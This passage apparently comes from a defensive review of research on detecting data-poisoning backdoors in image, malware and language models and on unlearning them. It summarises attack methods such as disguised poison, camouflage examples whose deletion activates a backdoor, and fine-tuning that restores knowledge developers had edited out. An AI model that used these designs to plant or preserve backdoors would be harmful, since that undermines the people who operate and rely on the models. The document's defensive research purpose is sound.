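Shan and colleagues tested a method for finding poisoned training examples on nine combinations of attack and dataset, including correctly labelled poison and a backdoor in a malware detector. In every combination, at least 98.4 percent of the examples the method identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8 percent of the poison. A search took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics processor. They also tested poison disguised as ordinary data. In one test, the disguise cut the attack's success rate from 99.5 to 28.3 percent, and the method still found 96.7 percent of the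 poison. With stronger disguises, the attack no longer worked at all.

These tests used image and malware classifiers. The method needs the full training set and finds only the poison behind the mistake under investigation, so a second backdoor would remain. It identifies only the poisoned examples, so the operator needs the data records to trace them to an account, a supplier or a compromised server.

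*Delta-Influence* (2024) also traces poison from as few as one affected test example, then retrains the model without the training examples it identified. In federated learning, *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) uses stored changes from selected rounds to find the participants responsible for a mistake.

### When some of the poison remains

Finding most of the poisoned data may not be enough to remove a backdoor. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor by altering 500 training pictures, 1 percent of the set. They then told the operator about only some of the altered pictures. Retraining from scratch without those pictures made no difference until the operator knew about more than 80 percent of the 500. Even 100 remaining altered pictures, about 0.2 percent of the data, could keep the backdoor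 working.

Shan and colleagues' method would miss about 16 of 500 poisoned pictures at its lowest detection rate, and those might be too few to sustain an attack. This may not hold for another model, because the number needed differs between attacks.

Selective Synaptic Dampening, an editing method, did better than retraining. It shrinks the parameters that matter much more to the known poison than to the remaining data. It removed the backdoor when the operator knew of only 10 percent of the poisoned pictures, but it lowered accuracy on unaffected pictures by 8.9 points on one dataset and 3.3 on another.

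The same method failed completely when Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of many pictures between two classes, such as cats and dogs. They found that the backdoor depended heavily on a few parameters, while the effect of the swapped labels was spread over many. Shrinking a few parameters can break a link between a white patch and a wrong label but can't teach a model to distinguish the swapped classes.

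*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) made the method less sensitive to outliers and reduced its average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 percent. Another approach uses the known poison to look for more. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) trains a reference model to learn the backdoor and forget other things, then uses it to divide a suspect dataset into poisoned and harmless parts.

Goel and colleagues assumed that the known poisoned examples were a random sample of all the poisoned examples. But a real investigation usually begins with examples that caused a visible fault or came from a suspicious account. If the attacker used several styles of poison, investigators may learn little about the rest from these examples.

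### Whether editing can replace retraining

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested a much easier case, in which the operator knows exactly which training examples are poisoned. They gave each of eight unlearning methods this information and up to 10 percent of the compute used in the original training. They tested the methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, trained to classify film reviews.

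None of the methods consistently matched retraining without the poison, and their success depended on the attack. After 1,250 poisoned pictures had reduced the image classifier's overall accuracy to 69.6 percent, further training on the clean data raised it to 86.7 percent, compared with 89.2 percent for a model retrained without the poison. But further training generally failed against poison that targeted particular inputs, even when overall accuracy was high.

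Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons. Poison moves a model's parameters further than ordinary examples do, so undoing it takes more training steps than the budget allows. It also moves them in a direction that clean examples hardly affect. For example, training on a clean picture of a dog does little to change the model's response to a trigger that never appears in clean data. Experiments with simpler linear and logistic models supported both explanations.

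The same paper also showed that a common check on unlearning can mislead. Most of the methods did well when tested on whether an outsider could still tell that a deleted example had been in the training set. In a stricter test, the researchers added random noise to some training pictures, recorded it, and measured whether the edited model was still sensitive to that exact noise. It was, so some influence remained. An operator who wants to know whether a backdoor is gone should therefore try the backdoor itself, as well as checking for traces of the deleted data.

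*MUBox* (2025) also assumed that the operator had identified the poison, and found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method, which pushes many parameters towards zero, balanced accuracy and removal well when the attacker had flipped labels. Another maintained accuracy with 2,500 poisoned examples but not with 5,000.

*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) proposes a more targeted edit. The operator fine-tunes the model on examples that contain the trigger, measures how the parameters change, and uses that change to isolate and remove the backdoor. This avoids relying on clean examples, which don't contain the trigger. The method is easiest to use when the operator knows the trigger. The paper also considers an operator who has only a small set of clean data, which is closer to the situation of a company that has just noticed a fault.

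Edits to a model may not survive its next update. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki et al. (2025) found that fine-tuning on only 10 unrelated examples could bring back most of the dangerous knowledge that developers had edited out of language models. They did not test backdoors, but adaptive retraining fine-tunes a model repeatedly, so the operator should test for a removed backdoor again after every later update.

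Deleting data can activate a backdoor. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes an attack in which someone contributes correctly labelled poisoned examples together with camouflage examples that keep the backdoor inactive. The attacker later asks the operator to delete the camouflage, as a user might ask a company to delete personal data, and unlearning those examples activates the backdoor. An operator who accepts such requests needs to treat each deletion as an update, with its own tests and restore point.
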